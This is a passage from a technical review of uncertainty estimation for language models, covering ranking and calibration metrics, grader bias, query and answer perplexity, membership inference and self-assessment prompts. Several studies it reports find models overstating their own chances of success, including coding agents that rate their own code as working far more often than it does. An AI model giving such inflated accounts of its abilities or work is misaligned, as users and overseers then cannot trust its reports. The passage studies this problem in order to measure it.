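AUROC and PRR usually rank two measures in the same order, but not always. On maths problems with Qwen2.5 14B, Chen and colleagues found that Internal Confidence had a higher AUROC than a plain average of P(Yes) over layers and tokens (66.8% against 64.0%) but a lower PRR (28.2% against 32.3%).

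### Ranking is not calibration

Neither metric tests whether the scores are the right size. If a measure gives a group of queries a confidence of 80%, the model should answer about 80% of them correctly. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the queries into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In its standard form,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

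where n is the number of queries, B<sub>m</sub> is one of M bins, acc is the share of its queries that the model answers correctly and conf is their average confidence. Lower is better.

A measure can be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If a model answers 60% of queries correctly, giving every query a confidence of 60% produces an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%. Conversely, halving every score of a good measure leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated.

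Chen and colleagues' trivia results show that a measure can do well on ECE but poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. On Phi-3-mini, a measure based on the similarity of hidden states across layers had an ECE of 0.3% but an AUROC of 48.7%, slightly worse than chance. On Qwen2.5 14B, Internal Confidence had the best AUROC of the query-level measures, 71.9%, but an ECE of 26.5%. Plain averaging had an AUROC of 67.0% and an ECE of 3.5% on the same queries.

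Ranking matters more than calibration for deciding when to search for documents or call a larger model, because a developer with some labelled queries can choose the threshold that works best. Calibration matters when there are no labelled queries for choosing a threshold, or when a person will read the score as a probability. Query perplexity isn't a probability of being right, so someone must convert it into a probability before calculating its expected calibration error (ECE).

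### When the grader and the measure share a bias

All these metrics take the labels as given. Random labelling errors do limited damage, as Santilli and colleagues showed for AUROC. Let u be the share of "correct" labels that are really correct, and v the share of "incorrect" labels that are really incorrect. If the errors have no connection with the uncertainty scores, their result simplifies to

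$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (u + v - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

When u and v are both 0.9, a measure with a true AUROC of 80% appears to have 74%, and one with 70% appears to have 66%. Both scores are too low, but the better measure still scores higher.

That protection disappears when the same factor affects both the grader's errors and the measure's scores. Santilli and colleagues studied one such factor, answer length. Rouge-L F1 penalizes long answers, as it did with the sentence about Paris. Sequence probability, a common answer-level measure, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so it also falls as the answer gets longer. A long correct answer can therefore get both low confidence and the label "incorrect", and the test wrongly counts this as a successful prediction of an error.

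One study tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders on four question-answering datasets, using four models of about seven billion parameters. Changing the grader changed the ranking of the measures, especially the positions of sequence probability, answer perplexity and trained probes. The number of tokens or characters in an answer was competitive as an uncertainty measure when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model graded the answers.

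To find out which graders were reliable, the researchers collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. Graders based on language models agreed best with the human judgements. Rouge-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in order, came second. Recall doesn't penalise long answers, but a model can be marked correct for listing several answers that include the right one.

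Santilli and colleagues worked with answer-level measures. A query-level measure can't count the answer's tokens before the answer exists, but the query often indicates how long the answer will be. For example, "explain why" usually calls for a longer answer than "in what year". A probe trained on Rouge-L labels could therefore learn to predict long answers and be scored as if it had predicted errors. The mathematical argument covers this case too, because it applies to any property of the query or the answer that influences both the score and the grader's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may be another such property, since they can increase uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference.

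Using a language model as the grader reduces the length problem but can introduce others. If the same model grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty scores, its grading errors may correlate with the errors in its scores. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their maths test by grading with Mistral-Large, which was not one of the models they were assessing. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any such grader against human graders before using it on a new task. According to Agnimo and colleagues, another 2025 study, by Ielanskyi and colleagues, also found that rankings depend heavily on the grader and proposed combining several graders.

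### Hallucination on four benchmarks

The 46-measure comparison by Agnimo and colleagues asked whether uncertainty goes with hallucination specifically, not just with a poor match to a reference. Each benchmark defines an error differently:

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Writing from a supplied text | Human annotators found an unsupported passage | 57–67% |
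| PreciseWikiQA | Short questions based on Wikipedia | A model judge marked the answer incorrect | 86–93% |
| LongWiki | Long answers checked against Wikipedia | A score for supported claims fell below 0.5 | 74–89% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Questions about invented things | The model accepted the false premise | 83–96% |

The RAGTruth annotations apply only to existing responses, so the researchers fed each response back through the model that generated it and recorded the probability of every token.

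Most measures did moderately well or better on PreciseWikiQA, but the typical measure was close to chance on RAGTruth. The researchers compared the rankings of the measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13 between benchmarks for the same model, but between models on the same benchmark it ranged from 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal to 0.71 on LongWiki. A measure that does best on trivia may therefore do badly on summaries, even with the same model.

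Length also mattered on RAGTruth, though there it appears to be a real cause of errors, since people labelled the responses and a longer response has more room for an unsupported claim. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 75% on those responses, higher than any of the uncertainty measures. Among responses of similar length, its AUROC was only 54–57%, barely better than chance. Sequence probability remained useful among Mistral 7B responses of similar length but was near or below chance for both Llama models.

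On LongWiki, whether a response counts as an error depends on its length. The score is an F1 that combines precision, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia, with recall, the number of supported claims out of a quota of 32. A response with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32, which gives an F1 of 0.48. It counts as an error even though it contains nothing false. Agnimo and colleagues examined other cut-offs for this reason and used the continuous score for PRR.

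Replacing the Llama judge with a Qwen model made little difference on the two benchmarks with short answers. On LongWiki, the Qwen judge flagged fewer responses as hallucinated, but the two judges ranked the responses similarly, so the results for the uncertainty measures still held.

Some of the worst results came from measures that learn what the model's hidden states look like for a typical response and treat distance from that as uncertainty. Two of them ranked among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, and a third did so in seven. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly suggest that these measures fail because a hallucinated response comes from the same model as a correct one, so its hidden states need not look unusual. The distance measures aren't trained on examples labelled right or wrong, so their results aren't evidence against probes that are, such as Ji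 and colleagues' classifier.

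## Perplexity of the query

Query perplexity combines the probabilities a model assigns to a question's tokens into one number, which is lower when the model predicts the wording better.

### Calculating it

For a query of N tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right)$$

A token's surprisal is −log P. It is zero when the model gives the token a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were picking among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

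Suppose a question has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. If the last token is instead a rare name with a probability of 0.001, the product is 1/16,000 and the perplexity is 11.25, about four times as high.

Benchmark questions usually come with instructions. Ji and colleagues print one query that begins "Given a scientific question, generate a correct answer to it", and Chen and colleagues count their whole prompt template as part of the query. Suppose twelve instruction tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, come before the four-token question. The two perplexities become 2.18 and 3.08, so the rare name multiplies the perplexity by 1.4 instead of 4.

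A fixed template can't change the order of two questions with the same number of tokens, because it adds the same surprisal to both totals. But it can reverse the order of questions with different lengths, as in the last two rows here:

| Question | Perplexity alone | Perplexity after the template |
|---|---|---|
| Four fairly common tokens | 2.83 | 2.18 |
| The same, ending in a rare name | 11.25 | 3.08 |
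| Two tokens with a probability of 1/8 each | 8.00 | 2.44 |
| Eight tokens with a probability of 1/4 each | 4.00 | 2.64 |

Instructions cause a further problem when a dataset mixes tasks. If all translation requests start with one instruction and all summarization requests with another, their perplexities will differ whatever text follows. A single threshold could then separate translation from summarization instead of easy queries from hard ones.

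Perplexity also depends on how the model's vocabulary splits words into tokens. Suppose the rare name takes three tokens instead of one, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The probability of the whole question barely changes, but its perplexity drops from 11.25 to 5.20 because the average now includes two more high-probability tokens. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another with a different vocabulary.

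### The assumption behind the baseline

Ji and colleagues justify the perplexity baseline by imagining an ideal training corpus that contains every possible query with a faithful answer. Predicting a hallucination would then only require checking whether the query is in the corpus, and perplexity is a rough way to check. But every query would be in such a corpus, so there would be nothing to predict. The argument makes more sense for a corpus that contains only some queries, each with a faithful answer. Even then, it assumes that low perplexity identifies the queries in the corpus and that the model has learned their answers.

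A question can have a low perplexity without appearing in the corpus. "What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday?" is grammatical and uses common words, so a model can predict much of it, but no surviving record has the answer. Models can also answer some questions that have a high perplexity. "wots teh captial of frnace" contains several improbable tokens, but any current chat model will reply "Paris".

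Real corpora also contain many questions without their answers. For example, "Who was Jack the Ripper?" must appear in any large collection of web text, although nobody knows the answer. Even when the corpus contains the answer, the model may not have learned it or may be unable to recall it, as Kandpal and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues found for rare facts.

A more basic difficulty is that much of a question's surprisal comes from the user's freedom to choose what to ask, not from what the model knows. After "What is the capital of", even a model that knows every capital should give "France" a modest probability, because the user could name any of almost 200 countries. The later tokens of a long name are probably more informative about the model's knowledge, since a model familiar with Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, should easily predict the end of the name from the beginning.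 Perplexity averages both kinds of token together with the rest of the question.

Chen and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, fit this criticism. Query perplexity was barely better than chance at predicting which questions the models would get right, with an AUROC of 52.4% for Phi-3-mini and 50.1% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

Perplexity also does not seem to reflect ambiguity. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) compares ambiguous Chinese sentences with versions that have only one reading. When the two were similar in length and meaning, their perplexities did not differ significantly. Sentences with added context generally had lower perplexity than those without, so a user who pastes in background material may lower the query's perplexity without making the question easier.

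### Giving some tokens more weight

Perplexity averages over every token in the query, which may hide a signal that only a few tokens carry. Ji and colleagues found that when their hidden-state classifier predicted a hallucination, tokens from unfamiliar names or with critical information influenced it more than the rest. In a question about evolution, one such token was "amniotes", the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals.

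Chen and colleagues tested four other ways of combining the same token probabilities. One of them, Min-K, comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, who used it to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Another uses attention weights, which set how much each token contributes when the model computes a hidden state. The last two columns apply the measures to the four-token question, using natural logarithms:

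| Measure | How it combines the tokens | Common tokens | Rare name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | Takes the highest surprisal | 1.39 | 6.91 |
| Summed surprisal | Adds up all the surprisals | 4.16 | 9.68 |
| Min-K | Averages the K highest surprisals (here K = 2) | 1.39 | 4.15 |
| Attention-weighted surprisal | Adds up the surprisals after weighting them (here by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7) | 1.25 | 5.11 |
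| Perplexity | Averages all the surprisals and takes the exponential | 2.83 | 11.25 |

Chen and colleagues call the summed version "predictive entropy". It is the negative logarithm of the whole query's probability. The name is confusing because entropy normally averages surprisal over all the texts a model might produce, while this score covers only the text the user wrote.

On Qwen2.5 14B, the five measures had these AUROCs:

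| Measure | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Summed surprisal | 59.3% | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Min-K | 59.9% | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Attention-weighted surprisal | 59.1% | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| Perplexity | 59.1% | 60.1% | 54.0% |

Scoring each question by its least likely token did not help. The template may be part of the reason, because if it contains a token less likely than any in the questions, every question gets the same score. The freedom-of-choice problem also applies, since the least likely token is often just where the user names a topic.

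The difference was clearest on the maths problems, where summed surprisal beat perplexity by 12.4 points. The gap was similar for the other two models, at 63.6% against 53.6% for Phi-3-mini and 66.1% against 53.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. On science questions, perplexity beat summed surprisal for all three models.

Length is a plausible explanation, though Chen and colleagues did not test it. If the four-token question were twice as long with the same pattern of probabilities, its perplexity would still be 2.83, but its summed surprisal would double to 8.32. The sum therefore depends partly on the number of tokens. A longer maths problem tends to contain more quantities and require more steps, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake, whereas extra words in a science question may only add clues.

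Using the number of tokens alone as the score would test the length explanation. If that score came close to 66%, the token probabilities would be adding little. Chen and colleagues' results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, only partly support the length explanation. Summed surprisal scored much higher than perplexity for Phi-3-mini (65.6% against 55.2%), slightly higher for Llama 3.1 8B (56.4% against 54.2%) and almost the same for Qwen2.5 14B (53.8% against 53.7%).

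A similar pattern appears when researchers score answers instead of questions. In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) compared an answer's summed surprisal with its average surprisal in five open models. On both trivia and science questions, the sum had the higher AUROC for four of the five. For Falcon-11B on science questions, it reached 79.7%, against 57.3% for the average. But they graded the answers by Rouge-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3, so part of the sum's lead could come from a bias against long answers that Santilli and colleagues described and that the sum and Rouge-L share.

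### Perplexity of the answer

The same formula works much better on the answer than on the question. These are Chen and colleagues' AUROCs for Qwen2.5 14B:

| Dataset | Perplexity of the query | Perplexity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.1% | 75.1% |
| SciQ | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | 54.0% | 65.5% |

The probabilities of the answer's tokens are much more closely related to the model's knowledge than those of the query's tokens. "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Who first printed Hamlet?" differ by a couple of ordinary words, so their perplexities should be fairly close. But when answering, the model will probably give "Shakespeare" a probability near 1 for the first question and divide the probability among several names for the second. Answer perplexity is slow to compute, taking 5.6 to 12.9 seconds per question on these datasets.

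Some studies compute perplexity over the question and answer together, which mixes the two signals. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes perplexity as usually covering the whole sequence, but computes it only over the generated text so that differences in prompt likelihood do not distort the comparison. Interpreting a good result for perplexity therefore requires knowing which tokens were included.

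Low perplexity does not guarantee a correct output, even in very simple tasks. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model can correctly copy every initial stretch of some endless sequence with 90% confidence, then at every sufficiently great length there is a string that it copies wrongly with a perplexity at most slightly above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Such strings could be very rare in practice.

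### Detecting unfamiliar kinds of text

Perplexity might still be useful for the more modest purpose of recognising text unlike anything in the training data, known as out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity for this on a model that summarised BBC news and another that translated English into French. They gave each model text from other sources and checked whether perplexity could distinguish it from text like the training data.

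The experiment used the perplexity of the output. Both models were encoder-decoders, in which one part of the network processes the input and another writes the output. This design gives no probabilities for the input's tokens, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about query perplexity.

They compared perplexity with a measure based on hidden states. It averages the encoder's last-layer hidden states for the input into one vector, z, and calculates how far that vector lies from those of the familiar text:

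$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of the familiar vectors and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they spread out. The researchers then subtracted the distance from a broad collection of web text. The result is high only when an input is further from the familiar text than from text in general. In this test, AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a familiar one:

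| Model's task | Unfamiliar text | Output perplexity | Relative distance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.4% | 82.8% |
| Summarising | News from 38 publications | 66.5% | 93.0% |
| Summarising | Reddit stories | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| Translating | The Koran | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Translating | Information technology | 34.3% | 95.9% |
| Translating | Law | 39.2% | 38.9% |

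Perplexity did well on Reddit stories, which are very different from BBC articles. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles it was worse than chance, meaning the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar news than the familiar news. Ren and colleagues often saw the model summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", which may help explain this result. A stock sentence like that can have a very low perplexity even when it is useless as a summary.

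The distance measure was much better except on legal text, where both scores were below chance. The legal text shared more individual words with the translation model's training data than any other test set did, which may be why no method detected it as unfamiliar.

These results don't show that distance predicts errors. Distance-based measures were among the worst at detecting hallucinations in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, and an unfamiliar text can be easy to translate. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was a reasonable guide to output quality when the input was familiar. When the input was unfamiliar, combining perplexity with distance worked much better than perplexity alone.

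### Detecting text from the training data

The ideal-corpus argument holds only if perplexity indicates whether a particular text was in the training data. Researchers studying membership inference have tested this directly, mostly on passages much longer than a question.

Shi and colleagues expected a text from outside the training data to contain a few very improbable words, and a text from the training data to contain fewer. Their Min-K% score averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens, and they chose k = 20 using a separate validation set. On WikiMIA, the dataset of old and new Wikipedia pages, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 72% across five models, compared with 67% for perplexity. But the old and new pages come from different years, and Das and colleagues separated them far better without using any model.

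Another result suggests that these scores depend on something other than exact membership. Shi and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's paraphrases of the pages. These paraphrases should not have appeared word for word in the training data, yet perplexity's AUROC on them was within two percentage points of its AUROC on the originals for all five models. The models may have been familiar with the older events regardless of wording, or the scores may have reflected the period in which the text was set.

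In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in dates by testing Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has an official set of held-out texts from the same sources. One of their methods scores each text by its loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity and so ranks texts in the same order. With a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this method had an AUROC of 51.6% on Wikipedia and 51.3% on the Pile as a whole. Computer code from GitHub was the exception, at 67.8%.

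They suggest two causes. A large model typically trains on each text about once, among billions of others, so one text leaves little trace. New text also repeats a lot of old text. In the held-back samples from Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed Central, between 32% and 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. Choosing different unseen texts changed the Wikipedia result considerably:

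| Unseen Wikipedia texts | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Held back at random | 51.6% |
| Held back, with no more than 20% of seven-word sequences in the training data | 66.6% |
| Written from August 2023 onwards | 68.0% |

Perplexity therefore reflects how closely a text resembles the training data, and barely indicates whether that exact text was included. This is less of a problem for queries, because a user would rather know whether the model has trained on similar material than on the same sentence. But similar wording is still a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer.

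Perplexity is also a fragile measure. Duan and colleagues took passages of up to 200 words from the training data and replaced a single random token in each with another from the vocabulary. They set thresholds that would wrongly accept 1%, 5% or 10% of unseen texts as training data. At all three thresholds, the perplexity method accepted none of the altered passages. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, the strictest threshold accepted almost none of the passages, and the loosest accepted about 2.5% of those from arXiv and 2.3% of those from Wikipedia. The method was less likely to recognise a lightly reworded training text than to mistake a new text for training data. An unusual synonym or a typing error in a question could have a similar effect.

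Some of a text's perplexity comes from the text itself, since a list of serial numbers is hard for any model to predict. Duan and colleagues tested a correction for this, which subtracts the loss of a second, reference model:

$$f(x) = \mathcal{L}(x; M) - \mathcal{L}(x; M_{\text{ref}})$$

The score then depends only on the difference between the models, so a text that is hard for both models scores near zero. The correction raised the AUROC on the whole Pile from 51.3% to 55.8%, the best of the five methods but still close to chance. The second model must be trained on similar but mostly separate data, which is hard to arrange because most developers collect the same web pages.

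Short questions add to these problems. Shi and colleagues cut their texts to between 32 and 256 words and found that shorter ones were harder to classify. Many factual questions have fewer than 20 tokens. At k = 20, Min-K% would score a ten-token question on two tokens, one of which is likely to be the name the user asked about.

*Gap-K%* (2026) introduces a detection score based on the gap between the model's top-ranked token and the token that came next. In its comparison tables, neither Min-K% nor its refinement, Min-K%++, is consistently ahead of the other. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) still describes exact membership as "a blurred target". A new text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrase of a training text may keep its information without matching its words. Most questions to a chatbot are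 closer to the paraphrase, because users ask about well-known facts in their own words.

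## Asking the model whether it can answer

A self-assessment prompt is the simplest query-level measure. The user asks the model directly whether it can answer, so a query shouldn't score well just because its wording is common, which can happen with perplexity. The main problem is that models tend to answer yes.

### The two prompts

Ji and colleagues tested two versions of the self-assessment prompt on Llama 2 7B. The zero-shot version consists of the query, then the question "Are you capable of providing an accurate response to the query given above?", then an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no" and ignore the content of the query. Without that instruction, a chat model given "What is the capital of France?" may answer "Paris".

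The in-context prompt opens with almost the same question and instruction. It then lists example queries, each labelled "yes" or "no", followed by the new query and the word "Answer:", so the model only has to continue the pattern.

The two prompts differ in whether they include examples and in where they place the question about the model's abilities. The model processes a prompt in order, so the query's hidden states can reflect that question only in the in-context prompt, where the question comes before the query. A difference in results could come from either the examples or the order.

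Chen and colleagues also put the instruction first. Their prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant that assesses whether it can answer accurately, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. They use the probability of "Yes" rather than the written reply.

### A word, a probability or a percentage

P(Yes) takes only the model's scores, z, for "Yes" and "No" as the next token and applies softmax to those two:

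$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

P(Yes) is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), where p is the next-token probability over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives 0.60 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No" and 0.20 to other tokens, P(Yes) is 0.75. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.75, even though the model was very likely to write something else, so it is worth checking that the two words together have most of the probability. "Yes" and "yes" are usually separate tokens, so a researcher has to decide which ones to count.

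If "Yes" and "No" are the two likeliest tokens, the written reply under greedy decoding is "Yes" whenever P(Yes) is above 0.5. Everything else about the probability is lost:

| Query | Can the model answer it? | P(Yes) | Written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| B | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| C | No | 0.84 | Yes |
| D | No | 0.66 | Yes |

P(Yes) ranks both answerable queries above both unanswerable ones, so its AUROC is 100%. The written replies are identical, which makes every pair a tie and gives an AUROC of 50%. For any yes-or-no reply, counting ties as half simplifies the AUROC to

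$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{\text{yes}} + r_{\text{no}}\right)$$

where r<sub>yes</sub> is the share of answerable queries that get a "yes" and r<sub>no</sub> is the share of unanswerable queries that get a "no". A model that says "yes" to 99% of the queries it can answer and "no" to 5% of those it can't has an AUROC of 52%.

P(Yes) ranks real queries much less accurately than in this example. Across three models, Chen and colleagues measured AUROCs of 55.4% to 67.8% on trivia, 58.4% to 61.3% on science questions, and 52.6% to 55.0%, close to chance, on maths problems. Averaging P(Yes) over layers and tokens, as Internal Confidence does, often improves the ranking.

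P(Yes) is the probability that the model generates the word "Yes", which may differ from the probability that its answer is correct. The mismatch is clearest for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where P(Yes) had an expected calibration error of 78.9%. Models of this size get few SimpleQA questions right, so for the error to be that large, P(Yes) must have been high for most of the questions the model got wrong.

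A third option is to ask the model for a number. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model predicts its probability of success before solving each problem, and afterwards estimates the probability that its answer is correct. These estimates are called "feeling of knowing" and "judgement of learning", terms from research on human memory, and only the first is a query-level measure.

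A stated percentage can distinguish between some queries that would all get a "yes", and it needs no access to token probabilities. But the percentage is generated text, and a model that writes "95%" for every query ranks them no better than one that always writes "yes". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cautions that stated numbers and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. A model's P(Yes) of 80% is therefore not directly comparable with its written "80%".

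### Almost always "yes"

Both of Ji and colleagues' prompts had a recall of 99%, meaning that when Llama 2 could answer a query faithfully, it almost always said that it could. But it also tended to say so for queries on which it then hallucinated. Ji and colleagues give no separate figure for those queries, but they describe both prompts as overconfident. They found that the in-context prompt did only slightly better than the zero-shot one.

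The fitted threshold gives perplexity an advantage over a prompt to which the model always answers "yes". If Llama 2 hallucinates on 70% of the queries, the prompt is 30% accurate, while even an uninformative perplexity score could reach about 70% with a threshold that labels every query a hallucination. Perplexity beat both prompts in Ji and colleagues' tests, but some of that lead may come from the threshold.

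Ji and colleagues note that this 2024 finding agrees with a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models were mostly overconfident when they stated their confidence in words or numbers. These results concern older models, and the overconfidence could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Training towards helpful replies

Developers train chat models on human preferences, often using a second network, called a reward model, that scores replies as a person might. If the reward model scores a confident reply above a hesitant one, the chat model learns to sound confident. *Agentic Large Language Models* offers this as a possible reason why training on human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities.

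This evidence is indirect. GPT-4's calibration got worse for the probabilities of answers, while a self-assessment prompt is about whether the model can produce an answer. A more direct test would give a model the same self-assessment prompt and queries before and after this training. If P(Yes) rose on queries the model still got wrong, the training would be the likely cause.

### Judging the kind of question

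A model can also answer "yes" because the question resembles ones it can usually answer. For example, it may answer many questions about French kings correctly but be unable to answer "Which French king built this chateau?"

Chen and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. Its questions are ones that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The subjects are familiar, but a model may have learned the misconception along with them. P(Yes) had an AUROC of 39.6% for Phi-3-mini and 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are below chance, so P(Yes) tended to be higher on the questions the models got wrong.

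Even a model that judged its command of a subject perfectly would have trouble predicting how well it would do on a particular task. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models estimated probabilities from data about individual cases. Their ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, were comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance. Performance also varied a great deal between tasks built on the same dataset, so subject expertise did not explain the variation.

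If a model judges the question rather than its own knowledge, other models should reach similar verdicts. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examines this on six benchmarks, including legal reasoning, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model says in advance whether it can solve a problem, in a single yes-or-no reply, and the paper compares the replies to find patterns shared across models. It attributes the models' confidence to a shared mechanism and finds no sign that each model has knowledge of its own particular abilities. Yes-or-no replies would hide small differences between models that P(Yes) might show, but many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities.

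Two command-line tasks show that models don't always share a verdict. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. Each estimated its chance of success from the task description and then made 32 attempts:

| Task | Model | Predicted success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication over a websocket | GLM-5.2 | 88% | 26 of 32 |
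| Authentication over a websocket | Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 0 of 32 |
| Registering a machine-learning model | GLM-5.2 | 96% | 29 of 32 |
| Registering a machine-learning model | Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 1 of 32 |

In the first task, the two models seem to have judged the same description and ignored their own abilities. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its failure well. Suvarna and colleagues chose these tasks as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

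### Sensitivity to wording

The wording of the request can change a model's confidence by as much as 15 percentage points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, models that read files and run commands to complete a programming task. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it worked. One prompt asked the reviewer to check whether the code was correct, and the other told it to look for bugs first.

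| Model | Overconfidence when checking | Overconfidence when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 20 points |

Overconfidence here is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates almost equally for code that worked and code that didn't (by 11 and 12 points). This had much the same effect as subtracting a constant, and the model was no better at ranking working code above faulty code. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for faulty code, which raised their AUROCs, but the increases weren't statistically significant.

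These reviews took place after the attempt, so they are only indirect evidence of how wording might affect the answer to a question asked beforehand. Reviewers who looked for bugs also took about 23 steps on average, compared with 13 for the others, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra work and not just the change in tone. A model that gives a single reply to "can you answer this?" does no such investigation, so rewording the question is more likely to shift all the scores than to add information.

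### What examples in the prompt can teach

Labeled examples in the prompt can show the model the expected format and suggest how often "no" is the right reply and which kinds of question usually get one. They don't change the model's weights, and a "no" next to a question about a village school doesn't indicate whether the model knows who wrote Hamlet. The examples are useful only if their labels come from grading the model's own answers, because labels from a weaker model would overstate how often the model fails.

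Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran an experiment that shows which of these hints models use. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success, with its earlier contracts, solutions and results still in the prompt. Each model went through 512 such sequences.

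By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. Even the models that became more selective barely improved at telling which tasks they could solve. Between the first contract and the ninth, AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they had failed half the tasks so far.

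The models that improved therefore learned mainly that they failed often, and much less about which tasks they would fail on. Even their greater caution was mostly risk aversion over the $1, since the number of contracts they accepted fell much more than their estimated chance of success did.

This may help explain why Ji and colleagues' examples made so little difference. Llama 2 was smaller and older than the models in the contract experiment, and its examples came from a list rather than from its own attempts. When describing the prompt, Ji and colleagues do not say how many examples it contained or how they chose them. Their template shows a "no" followed by a "yes".

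The choice, order and balance of the examples can also bias the reply. A language model continues patterns, so four examples labelled "yes" and one labelled "no" make another "yes" more likely, whatever the query. The last label may influence the reply more than earlier ones. If all the "no" examples are about chemistry, the model may reply "no" to other chemistry queries because of their topic.

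The simplest form of such a bias adds the same amount, b, to the difference between the two scores for every query:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\left(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} + b\right)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. Suppose the difference is 3 for an easy query and 1 for a hard one. Without bias, P(Yes) is 0.95 for the easy query and 0.73 for the hard one, so the written reply to both is "yes". If a set of examples with many "no" labels makes b equal to −2, P(Yes) falls to 0.73 and 0.27, and the written reply to the hard query becomes "no". The written replies now distinguish the two queries, but the AUROC hasn't changed because the ranking is the same. A lopsided set of examples can therefore make a yes-or-no prompt look better by moving its threshold, without adding any information about the queries.

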